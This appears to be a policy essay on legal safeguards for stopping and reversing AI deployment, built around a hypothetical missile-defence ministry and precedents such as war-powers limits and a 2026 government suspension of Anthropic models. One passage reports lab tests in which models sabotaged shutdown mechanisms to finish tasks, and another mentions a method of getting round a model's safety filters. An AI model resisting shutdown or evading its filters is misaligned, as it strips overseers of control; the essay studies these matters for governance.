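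Reviewers would serve fixed terms that the minister could not cut short. Current crew members would need similar protection, since they are likely to know most about the radar's errors. They also have jobs to defend, so the reviewers should try to reproduce any fault they describe before relying on their account.

Parliament could also give the reviewers a narrow veto. If the system shot down a civil aircraft in a test, they could block its authority to fire until it passed new tests. They could not block it just because they disliked the policy, and parliament could overrule them by an open vote. The minister could still reject the rest of their advice, as Truman did.

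After several years of approvals, members might wonder whether the reviewers were catching the software's faults. Parliament could test this by having a separate team hide 20 known faults in test copies of the software. If the reviewers missed six, Parliament could estimate that they miss roughly 30% of faults, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

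## Can a way back be required by law?

Even good reviewers will miss some faults in the missile-defence system that the ministry will discover only after deployment. The ministry can then return control to human crews only if it still has them. A reversibility requirement would make the ministry test this return before giving the system the power to fire.

A minister could satisfy a vaguely worded rule with one paragraph in a planning document, so parliament would have to settle several details:

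- What the ministry must be able to restore. Putting people back at the consoles is not enough if they can protect only half as many cities as before.
- How quickly. A crew may have to take over one battery in seconds during an attack, but the ministry could take weeks to return all ten to normal shifts.
- At what cost, and from which budget. A minister who has set no money aside can later say that going back is unaffordable.
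- Who may order the return and who carries it out. If only the manufacturer knows how to disconnect the system, the ministry depends on a company that would lose a contract.
- How outsiders will test all this, and what happens after a failed test.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines an irreversible decision by the expected cost of reversing it, which may be physical, strategic, legal or political as well as financial. Rehiring crews might be cheap, but a minister who told voters that the country no longer needed them may refuse to do it.

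Shu and Wei would give AI systems no authority over such decisions, partly because rare errors add up. If each decision independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss, 10,000 decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Their rule would keep the missile crews in charge permanently, so it is closer to a ban than to a reversibility requirement.

### Stopping is not restoring

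The United States once lost the ability to make part of its nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it produced a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its warheads, and then closed the plant. When it needed more to refurbish those warheads, almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and they had kept few records. Engineers built a new plant but could not reproduce the material until they found that an impurity in the old ingredients had been essential and that modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it.

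Missile crews probably have some knowledge of this kind, such as which radar shows false targets in cold weather. The old equipment can become unavailable too. If the maker of the consoles closes its production line and the other bidders leave the market, the ministry can still switch off the AI system but has nothing to replace it with.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how an engineer parked an oil train overnight above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. Air then leaked from the brakes, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

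Switching off a missile battery during an attack prevents it from hitting an airliner, but also from stopping missiles. The ministry needs a way to hand control to the crew while the radar and interceptors keep working.

When aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, airlines could fall back on other aircraft. The American regulator acted within days of the second crash but took 20 months to let the model fly again, after a software change, new pilot training and a fresh review. If airlines had scrapped every other aircraft, regulators would have faced much more pressure to end the grounding early.

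### Bans, approvals and disclosures

Legislatures have written rules about irreversible decisions before, and some are much stricter than others. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, American federal agencies must publish a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources. The act doesn't forbid those commitments, so an agency that discloses that its dam will permanently flood a valley may still build it.

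Courts have used the phrase to help decide when an agency must do its study. In 1983 a federal appeal court considered oil leases in a national forest. The companies would need further permits before they drilled, but in some of the leases the government gave up its right to refuse drilling altogether. The court held that the government had to finish its study before it sold those leases, because the sale ended its power to refuse. By the same reasoning, the missile-defence ministry might make its irreversible commitment when it signs a contract with a ruinous cancellation fee, long before the last crew leaves.

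In May 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental statements harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had approved it after a study of about 3,600 pages, but an appeal court wanted more analysis of the effects of extra drilling and refining. All eight justices who took part sided with the board. In the main opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the act purely procedural and told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what to study and in how much detail. He added that a flaw in a statement does not by itself justify cancelling an approval. If a ministry under a similar law underestimated the cost of rebuilding its crews, a court would probably do little about it.

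The Endangered Species Act uses nearly the same words in a prohibition. While an agency consults wildlife experts about a project, it may not make an irreversible commitment that would rule out less harmful alternatives. The ban is temporary, but it stops the agency from making the consultation pointless.

France has the strictest of these rules. It plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste about 500 metres underground, in a project called Cigéo. A 2006 law required parliament to set the conditions for reversibility before the government could authorise the site (Assemblée nationale). Parliament did so in July 2016, in a law that defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the site or to reconsider earlier choices (quoted in Conseil constitutionnel, 2023).

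The French government may not authorise a waste disposal site without a guarantee of reversibility lasting at least 100 years. The Senate committee report by Raison (2016) records that the bill also added a pilot phase, during which the operator must practise removing waste packages. France plans to close the site permanently, but only a new law can permit that irreversible step, so a later parliament must vote on it.

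Environmental groups objected that the law did not guarantee reversibility beyond 100 years, but the Conseil constitutionnel upheld it in October 2023. The guarantee may also be impossible to keep in practice. In an extract posted by Bure-en-Retz, an inquiry commission on nuclear safety thought that operators could probably retrieve the waste only in the first decades. Keeping the tunnels open also makes the site less safe if a later government neglects it, because sealed waste is better protected. Assemblée nationale records show that the waste agency applied for permission to build in January 2023, so the trial removals that could settle whether the waste can be retrieved are still some way off.

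American presidents have required approval rather than a way back. In July 1962 an American nuclear test in space left a belt of radiation that disabled several satellites. The following April, President Kennedy issued new rules in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963). An agency planning a large experiment that might do lasting environmental harm had to submit a detailed evaluation and tell the president's science adviser early enough to change, postpone or cancel the experiment. The adviser could carry out an independent study, and the experiment then needed the president's approval. For experiments with major national security implications, such as atmospheric nuclear tests, the national security adviser chose the review procedure case by case.

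Kennedy's rules also applied if an experiment was likely to provoke allegations of lasting harm, even if the agency was sure the allegations would be unfounded. This is a good trigger because an agency could not exempt itself just by being confident. But the rules did not require a way back, and a president could approve permanent harm if the experiment seemed important enough.

President Carter's directive NSC-25 of December 1977 covered the same kind of experiment and launches of nuclear systems into space. According to the American Institute of Physics, it in effect required the president to approve every such launch. In 2019 a White House memorandum replaced this process with a three-tier system that left only the riskiest government launches to the president.

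The European Law Institute has written model rules for public authorities that use automated decision-making. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the rules draw heavily on Canada's questionnaire. Under them, a decision scores 0 if it is easily reversible, 1 if it is likely to be reversible, 2 if it is difficult to reverse, and "3 or higher" if it is irreversible. A government could therefore set the last score high enough for irreversibility alone to make a system high-risk, which Canada's scoring does not do.

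The agency must then publish an impact assessment, give experts access to the source code and invite public comment. It must repeat the audit after six months and every two years after that. Because the process "results in a report and not a licence", a supervisory authority can make the agency reconsider but cannot overrule it.

| Rule | Type | If there is no way back |
|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act | Disclosure | The agency says so and may go ahead |
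| Endangered Species Act | Temporary ban | The agency waits if the step would rule out less harmful alternatives |
| French waste law | Ban | The government may not authorise the site |
| Kennedy's 1963 rules | Approval | The president may still approve |
| European Law Institute's model rules | Disclosure and reconsideration | The system scores as riskier, but the agency may go ahead |

Disclosure could be enough for the missile-defence ministry if parliament is willing to act on what it learns. A minister who has to admit that new crews would take four years to train might lose the vote. But if the government controls parliament, the admission may change nothing. The French rule would bind the minister in either case, but only if someone checks that the crews can come back.

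### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop button is useless unless the law also settles who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts. He compares four kinds of stop:

- An escalator has a simple stop. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. People still fail to use it. In February 2026 riders near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.
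- A chemical plant needs a sequenced stop. An abrupt shutdown can cause an explosion, so trained operators follow a set order.
- A railway needs a networked stop. Halting one train endangers the train behind it, so passengers, drivers and controllers have to coordinate.
- AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, need a distributed stop. Different companies control the model, the tools it uses and the servers it runs on, and the agent may try to get around the stop.

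In laboratory tests, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. Resistance was rarer, at about 16%, in a test that used realistic and harmless situations.

To find out what happens outside the laboratory, Perez studied 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models from rival companies classified each case separately. Where their classifications differed, he decided with rules he had set in advance and with his own judgement. He dropped 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

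In 972 of the remaining 1,213 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies intervened 58 times, courts 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers 34 times. A built-in technical cutoff stopped the system in only 32 cases. Only two of the 1,213 cases involved a system that resisted being stopped.

In 340 of the 972 cases where nobody used a stop, one was available. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist. Perez found that what was missing was usually legal authority. In 506 of the 632 cases, the technology was available but nobody had the power to require its use. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, the technology itself was usually missing (51 of 64 and 30 of 35 cases, respectively). A missile-defence system belongs with these cases, so the ministry responsible for it should worry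 at least as much about engineering as about legal powers.

The 80% figure does not measure how often people fail to stop dangerous AI systems, because the database collects things that went wrong and may omit harms that an operator quietly prevented. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. For example, he recorded no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a small child there in 2016.

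The classification was uncertain too. The two models' classifications matched in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. He resolved the disagreements. He also rechecked 24 cases where the classifications matched, mostly difficult ones, and changed five.

The finding that law was usually the missing part depends heavily on one convention. Perez treated harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap because he thought the main need was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. His evidence that institutions carry out most stops is much stronger. But he did not record whether anyone could return to an earlier arrangement afterwards, which a reversibility requirement is meant to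 ensure.

### What AI laws say about stopping

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the European Union's AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and one Californian law. Three of the seven apply to a running AI system. The other four mostly let someone suspend a service or end a licence.

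The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The act doesn't define a safe state or specify when the system may restart. Organisations that use a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, but they rely largely on the manufacturer's instructions to recognise one. Public authorities can order a recall but have no power over the stop button. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the missile-defence ministry would need its own rule.

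Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also order a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but no agency is specifically responsible for doing so. US AI laws give the government no such power, so it had to use export controls when it wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026.

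None of the 40 documents explains how several companies should stop a system together. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the servers that run the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Interrupting only one may not be enough. If a company stops the model, the agent's program can still carry out instructions it has already received.

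He therefore proposes requiring every company that controls one of these places to maintain a way to stop the agent there. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud providers and others to interrupt a specific activity. The order would need written reasons, a short time limit and conditions for restarting. Organisations that use AI systems would get access to the developer's test records. If they produced credible evidence of danger, the authorities would have to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings.

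Perez assumes that some stops will fail anyway, so he adds protections for that case. Machines under an AI agent's control would have a manual switch that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would need to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. For some actions, the law would require a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect, such as a hold on a large payment before it settles.

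The delay would work for the order to disband a crew but not for interceptors, because a missile battery cannot wait an hour before it fires. The manual switch is also riskier in a war, because an enemy might try to use it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The ministry's system would have to check who was giving the order, and do so quickly enough that a real officer could still stop a launch.

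### What a government can keep

A ministry can keep its crews employed, but they will lose their skills if they only watch a screen. In the two-period example, deployment is worth 10 with a perfect way back and 4 with none. Suppose the way back works with probability *w*, and the ministry has to go on using an unsound system if it fails. Deployment is then worth

4 + 6*w*.

If drills raise *w* from 0.5 to 0.9, the ministry should be willing to pay up to 2.4 for them. But the crews, the old consoles and the supply of spare parts must all be ready at once. If each has an independent 90% chance of being ready, *w* is only 0.73.

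A few successful drills do not prove that the crews are ready. Crews that fail one drill in five still have about a 7% chance of passing twelve in a row. Their chance of passing thirty in a row is about 0.1%. A ministry with ten batteries could run thirty drills in three months if each battery practised once a month.

Older methods can also survive if someone keeps teaching them. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after it dropped them, partly because hackers might disable satellite navigation. This was easy because the method was in textbooks and needed no updating. Old missile software is harder for a ministry to go back to, because it needs working computers to run on and someone to update it when the enemy builds a new missile.

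A staged rollout preserves more than a store of old equipment does. If two of the ten batteries stay under human control, their crews keep gaining real experience, manufacturers keep making the parts, and the ministry can compare human crews with the AI system every month. But those two batteries may miss missiles that the system would have stopped.

No fallback can recover a model's weights once they are published. Even the deletion of private copies is hard to verify. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its users' photographs, but had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Barnett warns that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it.

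A strict reversibility requirement would therefore ban the publication of model weights. A government laboratory could instead keep its model on its own servers and let hospitals use it remotely to test their networks. It could then cut off a criminal's access the same day. But the hospitals would have to show the laboratory how their networks work, and they would lose the tool if the laboratory closed. A government that decides the benefits of publication are worth the risk should say plainly that publication can't be undone, and make the decision under a stricter procedure.

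### A way back for the missile crews

Parliament could require that a crew be able to take over any battery within 30 seconds, and that the ministry be able to return all ten to full human operation within two days. The crews would have to stop at least as many simulated missiles as they did before the AI system arrived. The ministry would pay two years of crew costs into a separate fund before it handed each battery over to the AI system.

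Any officer on duty could take control with a physical switch that bypassed the system's software. Two senior officers would have to agree before the system could fire by itself again. If the battery lost contact with headquarters, control would pass to the crew. Similarly, a driver on a Victorian railway who heard a warning charge explode on the track and then saw no signal had to assume danger.

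In the unannounced drills, the parliamentary reviewers would sometimes feed the system false radar data, so that the crew had to notice the problem as well as solve it. If a crew failed a drill, its battery would stay under human control until the crew had passed two in a row. The ministry could not hand over any more batteries in the meantime.

For the first five years, parliament could refuse to consider the separate law on disbanding the crews. To show that it could reverse the decision, the ministry would also have to recruit one crew of beginners and train them using only its manuals, recordings and simulators. Serving crew members could not help, because they would not be there if the ministry had to start again. If the beginners reached the required standard in a year, parliament would know roughly how long the country would have to depend on a system it no longer trusted. If they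 never reached it, the ministry would have to keep its crews.

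## Do such procedures survive a crisis?

Ministers are most likely to break a decision procedure in a crisis, when they have the best excuse for it and the least time to correct a mistake. During a war, the missile-defence minister could waive the nine-month wait as too slow for an emergency. She could reinterpret it, arguing that a system with a supervisor at headquarters doesn't really fire by itself. She could bypass it by giving the order under another law, perhaps one on wartime production. She could also complete every step on paper but give the reviewers an hour to read a thousand pages. Even if she followed the procedure, the enemy could attack before the reviewers finished, and their report would arrive too late to matter.

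Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because its laws on war and emergencies set deadlines that anyone can check.

### The 60-day limit on war

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting wars without its approval. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* explains that a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours, and the report starts a 60-day clock. If Congress has not authorised the fighting by the end of the 60 days, the president must stop, so the default is to end the war. JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) notes that the president can take up to 30 more days, but only to withdraw safely.

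However, Congress left the word "hostilities" undefined. A House committee wrote at the time that the word covered even a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired", if there was a clear danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that he took it to mean American units actively exchanging fire with enemy units. Later administrations have often relied on his narrower definition.

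President Obama did so in 2011, when American aircraft took part in a NATO bombing campaign in Libya. The 60 days ran out in May, but the campaign continued until October. His administration argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the weapons in use were all limited. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally settle such questions inside the government, disagreed, but Obama overruled it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which his own party controlled, approved a text stating that the operation, including drone strikes, constituted hostilities, but the full Senate never voted on it.

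The Libya argument depends partly on how much danger American troops face, so it gives presidents more freedom as machines take over the fighting. In November 2025 the Trump administration used a similar argument about its attacks on boats it accused of carrying drugs. An unnamed official told the Washington Post that these were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of the strikes and the boats' crews were too far away to hurt any American. But the administration had reported strikes of the same kind to Congress in September. Under the official's argument, a country with fully autonomous weapons could bomb another for years without triggering the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit.

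Presidents have also stopped and restarted the clock. Ronald Reagan treated at least ten months of fighting with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as a series of separate incidents, each with its own report. Joe Biden's administration did much the same when it attacked Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CBS News reports that President Trump's notification to Congress on 2 March set a deadline of 1 May. He ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, quotes Hegseth telling a Senate committee on 30 April that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops in a ceasefire". On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated". Both chambers were in recess, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump tells Congress on 60th day of Iran conflict* (2026).

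Trump's claim was hard to reconcile with events, even under the narrow definition. The US Navy was still blockading Iran's ports. On 19 April a US destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. On 1 May Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." American forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats on 4 May, and the next day the top US general said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

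Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) points out that the letter also effectively reset the clock, so Trump could claim another 60 days if the fighting resumed.

Congress might not have stopped the war anyway. In an earlier vote, only 47 senators supported ending it. Even a majority would probably not have been enough, because a 1983 Supreme Court decision lets the president veto an order to withdraw, and 34 senators can sustain the veto. But the clock was supposed to end a war unless Congress approved it. Because presidents have reinterpreted one word, a war can now continue without that approval unless two thirds of each chamber vote to end it.

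The 60-day limit was also too long. The United States and Israel struck 17,000 targets in 40 days, according to a count by the monitoring group Airwars, cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Trump could have fully obeyed the law and still ordered every American strike before the ceasefire. Such a limit can restrain a long war, but an irreversible use of AI may happen in the first hour.

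### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

A declaration of national emergency works like a very broad waiver, letting a president use powers that the law withholds in normal times. In the 1970s a Senate committee found more than 470 such powers, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-343*, a senator warned that some of these powers could let a president take over communications, control transport or halt foreign trade.

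Congress tried to limit these powers with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists the act's main safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it without the president's signature, and each chamber would consider ending it every six months.

None of these safeguards has worked as Congress intended. The person who declares an emergency usually also decides whether to renew it, and can do so just by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows that the one-year limit has rarely mattered. Presidents declared 33 emergencies under the act up to 14 September 2001, and nine of them were still in force in June 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, just after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran.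 The centre lists only one of the 33 as having expired under the one-year rule, and a new emergency protecting the same property had replaced it a year earlier. Another technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, and the president then renewed it.

The Washington Times (2023) counted 41 emergencies in force in June 2023, and The Preamble counted 48 in March 2026. Many serve mainly to freeze the property of foreign officials and companies, so ending them all at once would also end sanctions that most members of Congress support. American life therefore depends less on emergency powers than the number suggests. But the number does show that yearly renewal is hardly a limit when the person who decides on it also benefits from it.

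Congress lost its power to end an emergency on its own after the same 1983 decision that weakened the War Powers Resolution. It also ignored its duty to review emergencies, and neither chamber voted on whether to end one until 2019, 43 years after the act became law. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 it ended the COVID-19 emergency with President Biden's signature, about a month before he had planned to end it himself.

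With 48 emergencies in force, each chamber should hold about 96 reviews a year. In half a century, each has held a few votes, nearly all since 2019. The act sets no penalty for missing a review, and the emergency continues if nobody holds one.

Presidents have neglected their duties too. The Washington Times complained that the Biden administration never produced the spending report the act required for the COVID-19 emergency, despite repeated requests from members of both chambers. Lawfare found that, excluding orders under the main sanctions law, Trump issued about as many emergency orders in one year as any of his predecessors had in an entire presidency.

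The *ARTICLE ONE Act*, which Representative Chip Roy proposed in the U.S. House in June 2026, would require Congress to approve emergency declarations. A president would need a majority in Congress to keep a declaration in force, whereas opponents now need two thirds to end one.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day he said the United States would certainly destroy them, and most of his advisers also favoured an air strike. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

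The discussion in between had some of the features that supporters of decision procedures want. Kennedy's advisers split into groups that wrote rival plans and criticised each other's. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak more freely. On 21 October he asked the general who would command an air strike whether it would destroy all the missiles, and the general said it would not. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide in 24 hours, it would have chosen a much riskier course.

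No law required any of this. Kennedy had approved a disastrous invasion of Cuba in April 1961 after a discussion in which its planners were also its main judges, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. A different president might have ordered the air strike on the first afternoon. Wider consultation would not necessarily have made the decision more cautious. When Kennedy told congressional leaders about the blockade two hours before his speech, several of them wanted an invasion instead.

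Kennedy also had unusually good conditions for waiting. Soviet leaders did not know he had found the missiles, and newspapers that learned part of the story agreed to hold it. His intelligence staff at first thought the missiles would not be ready for perhaps two weeks. A blockade gave him an option between doing nothing and bombing. It put pressure on the Soviet Union, and he could lift or tighten it, whereas he could not undo an air strike that had killed Soviet soldiers.

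Even here, lawyers helped by choosing a convenient word. Just Security points out that the administration called its blockade a "quarantine" because international law treats a blockade as an act of war. Officials may stretch a definition to justify a more cautious option as well as a more aggressive one.

After the six days, the president still did not know everything he needed to. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, along with short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet forces might have used against an invasion. American officials learned about those weapons only decades later.

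Events also nearly cut the discussion short. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb a missile site if this happened, but he did not order the strike. The same day another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo.

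Kennedy could hold back because a person still had to order the retaliation. If his government had automated it, the agreed response would have come within minutes of the loss of the plane. Worried about this sort of problem at the start of the crisis, he had told the Pentagon to repeat its orders that nobody in Turkey or Italy should fire American nuclear missiles without his permission. Officials objected that the standing orders already covered this, but he insisted.

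The crisis is therefore good evidence that a few days of organised argument can change a decision, but weaker evidence that a law could produce such argument. A law can require officials to write two plans or ask a general how likely an attack is to work, but it cannot ensure that a secret lasts six days or that the president wants to hear objections.

### The June 2026 order and directive

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could move from a voluntary AI policy to a compulsory one. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on advanced AI and computer security. He uses its opening section to praise his administration for removing bureaucratic constraints on AI developers.

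The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allowed up to 30 days before a developer released the model to other trusted partners. Agencies would decide which models qualified using secret tests of their ability to attack computer systems, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains. A White House spokeswoman called this a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Section 3(c) stated that the order did not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

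A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Mythos 5 was very good at finding flaws in software. In the public version, Anthropic added filters that passed requests about computer attacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

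At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The department used its power over exports. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

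The government's reason for the suspension was that somebody had shown it a way round Fable 5's filters. If the method worked well, criminals could have used the model to look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, and each day of delay might have let them find more. That is a good reason to act before holding a hearing. A suspension is also fairly easy to reverse, unlike an attack carried out in the meantime.

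Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the danger, and that the company had received only spoken evidence of one narrow method, which essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. It added that the US government and British testers had helped it test the filters before release. It argued that no developer could prevent every such bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

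Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its models back, and outsiders could not check its description of the government's secret evidence. But the government could have answered the company's technical points in writing, even if only for readers with security clearance. The directive was also poorly matched to the danger, because its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from helping to fix it.

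The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method, regained access for Fable 5 on 30 June and released it worldwide again on 1 July. Perez thinks most laws on stopping AI fail to provide for this kind of staged return, with evidence at each step. The new filter suggests that there was something to fix, although Anthropic would have had reason to build it even if the danger was slight.

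OpenAI also delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 model in late June, under protest, at the government's request. Its agreements with the government were voluntary, but two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI's managers probably wondered what would happen if they refused.

The episode lasted 19 days and did no obvious permanent harm. The precedent is more worrying, because an administration that had just ruled out compulsory approval could still stop a release without publishing a legal basis, a standard of evidence or a deadline for review. Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute. An emergency order that expired after a few days unless officials gave a court written reasons would have met most of that demand and still let the government act the same evening.

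### Approval at the speed of AI

A government can also keep a human in charge of a weapon but leave that person too little time to think. Members of Congress discussed this at a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for the hearing, from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. They warned that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission can hold hearings but cannot pass legislation.

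In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, a software platform that uses AI to help find targets. A Pentagon official later swore in a court filing that xAI's model Grok had contributed to work on Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though the time spent checking each one depends on how many people work at once. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 21 people checking around the clock. The Pentagon can find that many people. But if the staff who used to check 100 targets a day had to check 1,000, they would have three minutes for each instead of 30. The public figures don't include how many people did the checking, or how many targets planners had already studied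 before the war.

In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. Newer versions have probably improved a lot. But as a system gets better, its operators see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them, so they may miss the ones that remain.

During the first days of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Nobody has publicly blamed AI for it. According to Just Security, the latest reports indicate that commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date, though the Pentagon has not published its findings. If the reports are right, the checks had already produced a useful warning, so giving analysts more time would not have helped. A rule that stopped a strike until a named officer had answered the warning might have helped.

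The Pentagon's rules on human judgment are easy to change. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Hegseth's January AI strategy apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says federal law does not clearly prevent an AI weapon from choosing and killing a person without real human control.

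Senators introduced several bills in May and June to fill this gap. Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from monitoring people in the United States, and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances", but only for a system that made no more errors than trained people. A bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some weapons from review if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than the alternatives and Congress did not object. That exemption might grow quickly, because Congress would have to act to stop it.

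The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes Slotkin's three bans but drops her waiver. Even without a waiver, officials could reinterpret "appropriate" human judgment, as they did "hostilities". An officer who approves a target every three minutes exercises some judgment, and a Pentagon lawyer could call it appropriate. None of the bills sets a minimum time for checking a target or limits the number of targets one person may approve in an hour. Such limits would be harder to reinterpret, because anyone with the records could check whether they were followed.

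### Which safeguards have held

Courts have the best record of checking emergency powers, though it is uneven. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he gave the mills back. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that the country's founders knew emergencies could "afford a ready pretext for usurpation". In February 2026 the Court ruled that an emergency economic law did not authorize tariffs that Trump had been collecting for about a year.

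In both cases the judges asked whether the law gave the president that particular power, not whether the emergency was real. Judges are comfortable deciding the first question but usually defer to the president on the second. Lawfare argues that judges should examine claims of emergency more closely when a president may be acting in bad faith.

Companies that had lost money brought both of those cases. Judges have been much less willing to enforce the War Powers Resolution, and dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress over the wars in Kosovo and Libya because the members had no right to sue. The missile-defence ministry's law should therefore say who can sue. It could give that right to any member of parliament's defence committee, and require a ruling within a week. Eight weeks was fast enough for a steel mill, but would be too slow here because the crew would already have left.

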